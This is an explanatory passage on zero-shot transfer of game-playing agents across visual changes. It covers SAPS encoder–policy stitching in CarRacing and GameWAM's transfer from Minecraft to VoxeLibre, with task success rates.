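Sometimes an agent has already been trained on the new appearance, but for a different task. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAPS, a method that combines such an agent's encoder with another agent's policy.

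Two agents may encode the same facts in different ways. Suppose a racing agent trained on red backgrounds represents the car's distance from the centre of the road and its speed as (0.5, 2), while one trained on green backgrounds represents the same situation as (2, −0.5). Swapping the two numbers and changing the sign of one converts the first code to the second. SAPS estimates a conversion of this kind,

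z_green ≈ R z_red + b,

where R is a matrix and b a constant vector. It fits them to pairs of images that show the same situation in both colours. The red encoder can then drive the green agent's policy, and neither network needs retraining.

In CarRacing, the researchers combined encoders and policies from agents trained on green, red and blue backgrounds. The nine combinations averaged between −4 and 175 points without SAPS's conversion and between 786 and 859 with it. Networks trained on the same game and images can still learn incompatible representations. When both agents had trained on green and differed only in their random seed, the conversion was still necessary, raising the average from 175 to 822.

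The practical benefit is handling new combinations of look and task. A policy trained to drive slowly on green backgrounds scored 824 with an encoder trained on red ones, although no agent had trained to drive slowly on red. With four looks and four tasks, designers could in principle cover every combination by training seven agents instead of sixteen.

SAPS can't help with a new appearance that no agent has trained on. It also needs matching pairs of images, which Ricciardi and colleagues produced either by repeating the same actions in both versions of a deterministic game or by recolouring the images directly. If designers know the exact recolouring and can reverse it, they could restore the old colours and run the original agent instead.

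The method did much worse in LunarLander, where the player has to land a spacecraft. The researchers suspect that small errors in the conversion are enough to cause a crash.

### From Minecraft to VoxeLibre

A much larger model has played a game with different graphics without adapting its weights. In *GameWAM*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict both future images and the keyboard and mouse actions a player should take. They started its visual part from a video-generation model with 5 billion parameters and updated those parameters by training on Minecraft. The model learned by imitating recorded play and scripted demonstrations, not from rewards.

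The researchers then ran the model unchanged in VoxeLibre, a different game with a similar world made of blocks. They translated the controls with fixed rules and gave the model a short written instruction for each of six tasks. It had 20 attempts at each task.

| Task | Successes out of 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chop a tree | 17 | 85% |
| Place a block | 16 | 80% |
| Mine stone | 14 | 70% |
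| Kill a zombie | 12 | 60% |
| Mine iron ore | 10 | 50% |
| Kill a cow | 2 | 10% |

Overall, the model succeeded in 71 of 120 attempts (59 per cent). The success rate for any single task is a rough estimate because it is based on only twenty attempts, but the difference between trees and cows is too large to be chance.

VoxeLibre differs from Minecraft in its dynamics as well as its rendering, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new textures. The model may have failed to recognise the cow, or recognised it but failed to hit it because movement or combat works differently. Guo and colleagues present the experiment as a diagnostic and don't claim broad transfer to other games.

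The paper also gives no Minecraft scores for the same six tasks, so the generalisation gap is unknown. GameWAM's average over more than 800 Minecraft tasks was 46.6 per cent, lower than its average in VoxeLibre, but the VoxeLibre tasks were deliberately simple. Running the same model on the same Minecraft tasks with different textures would measure the effect of appearance much more directly, because players can replace the game's textures without changing its rules.
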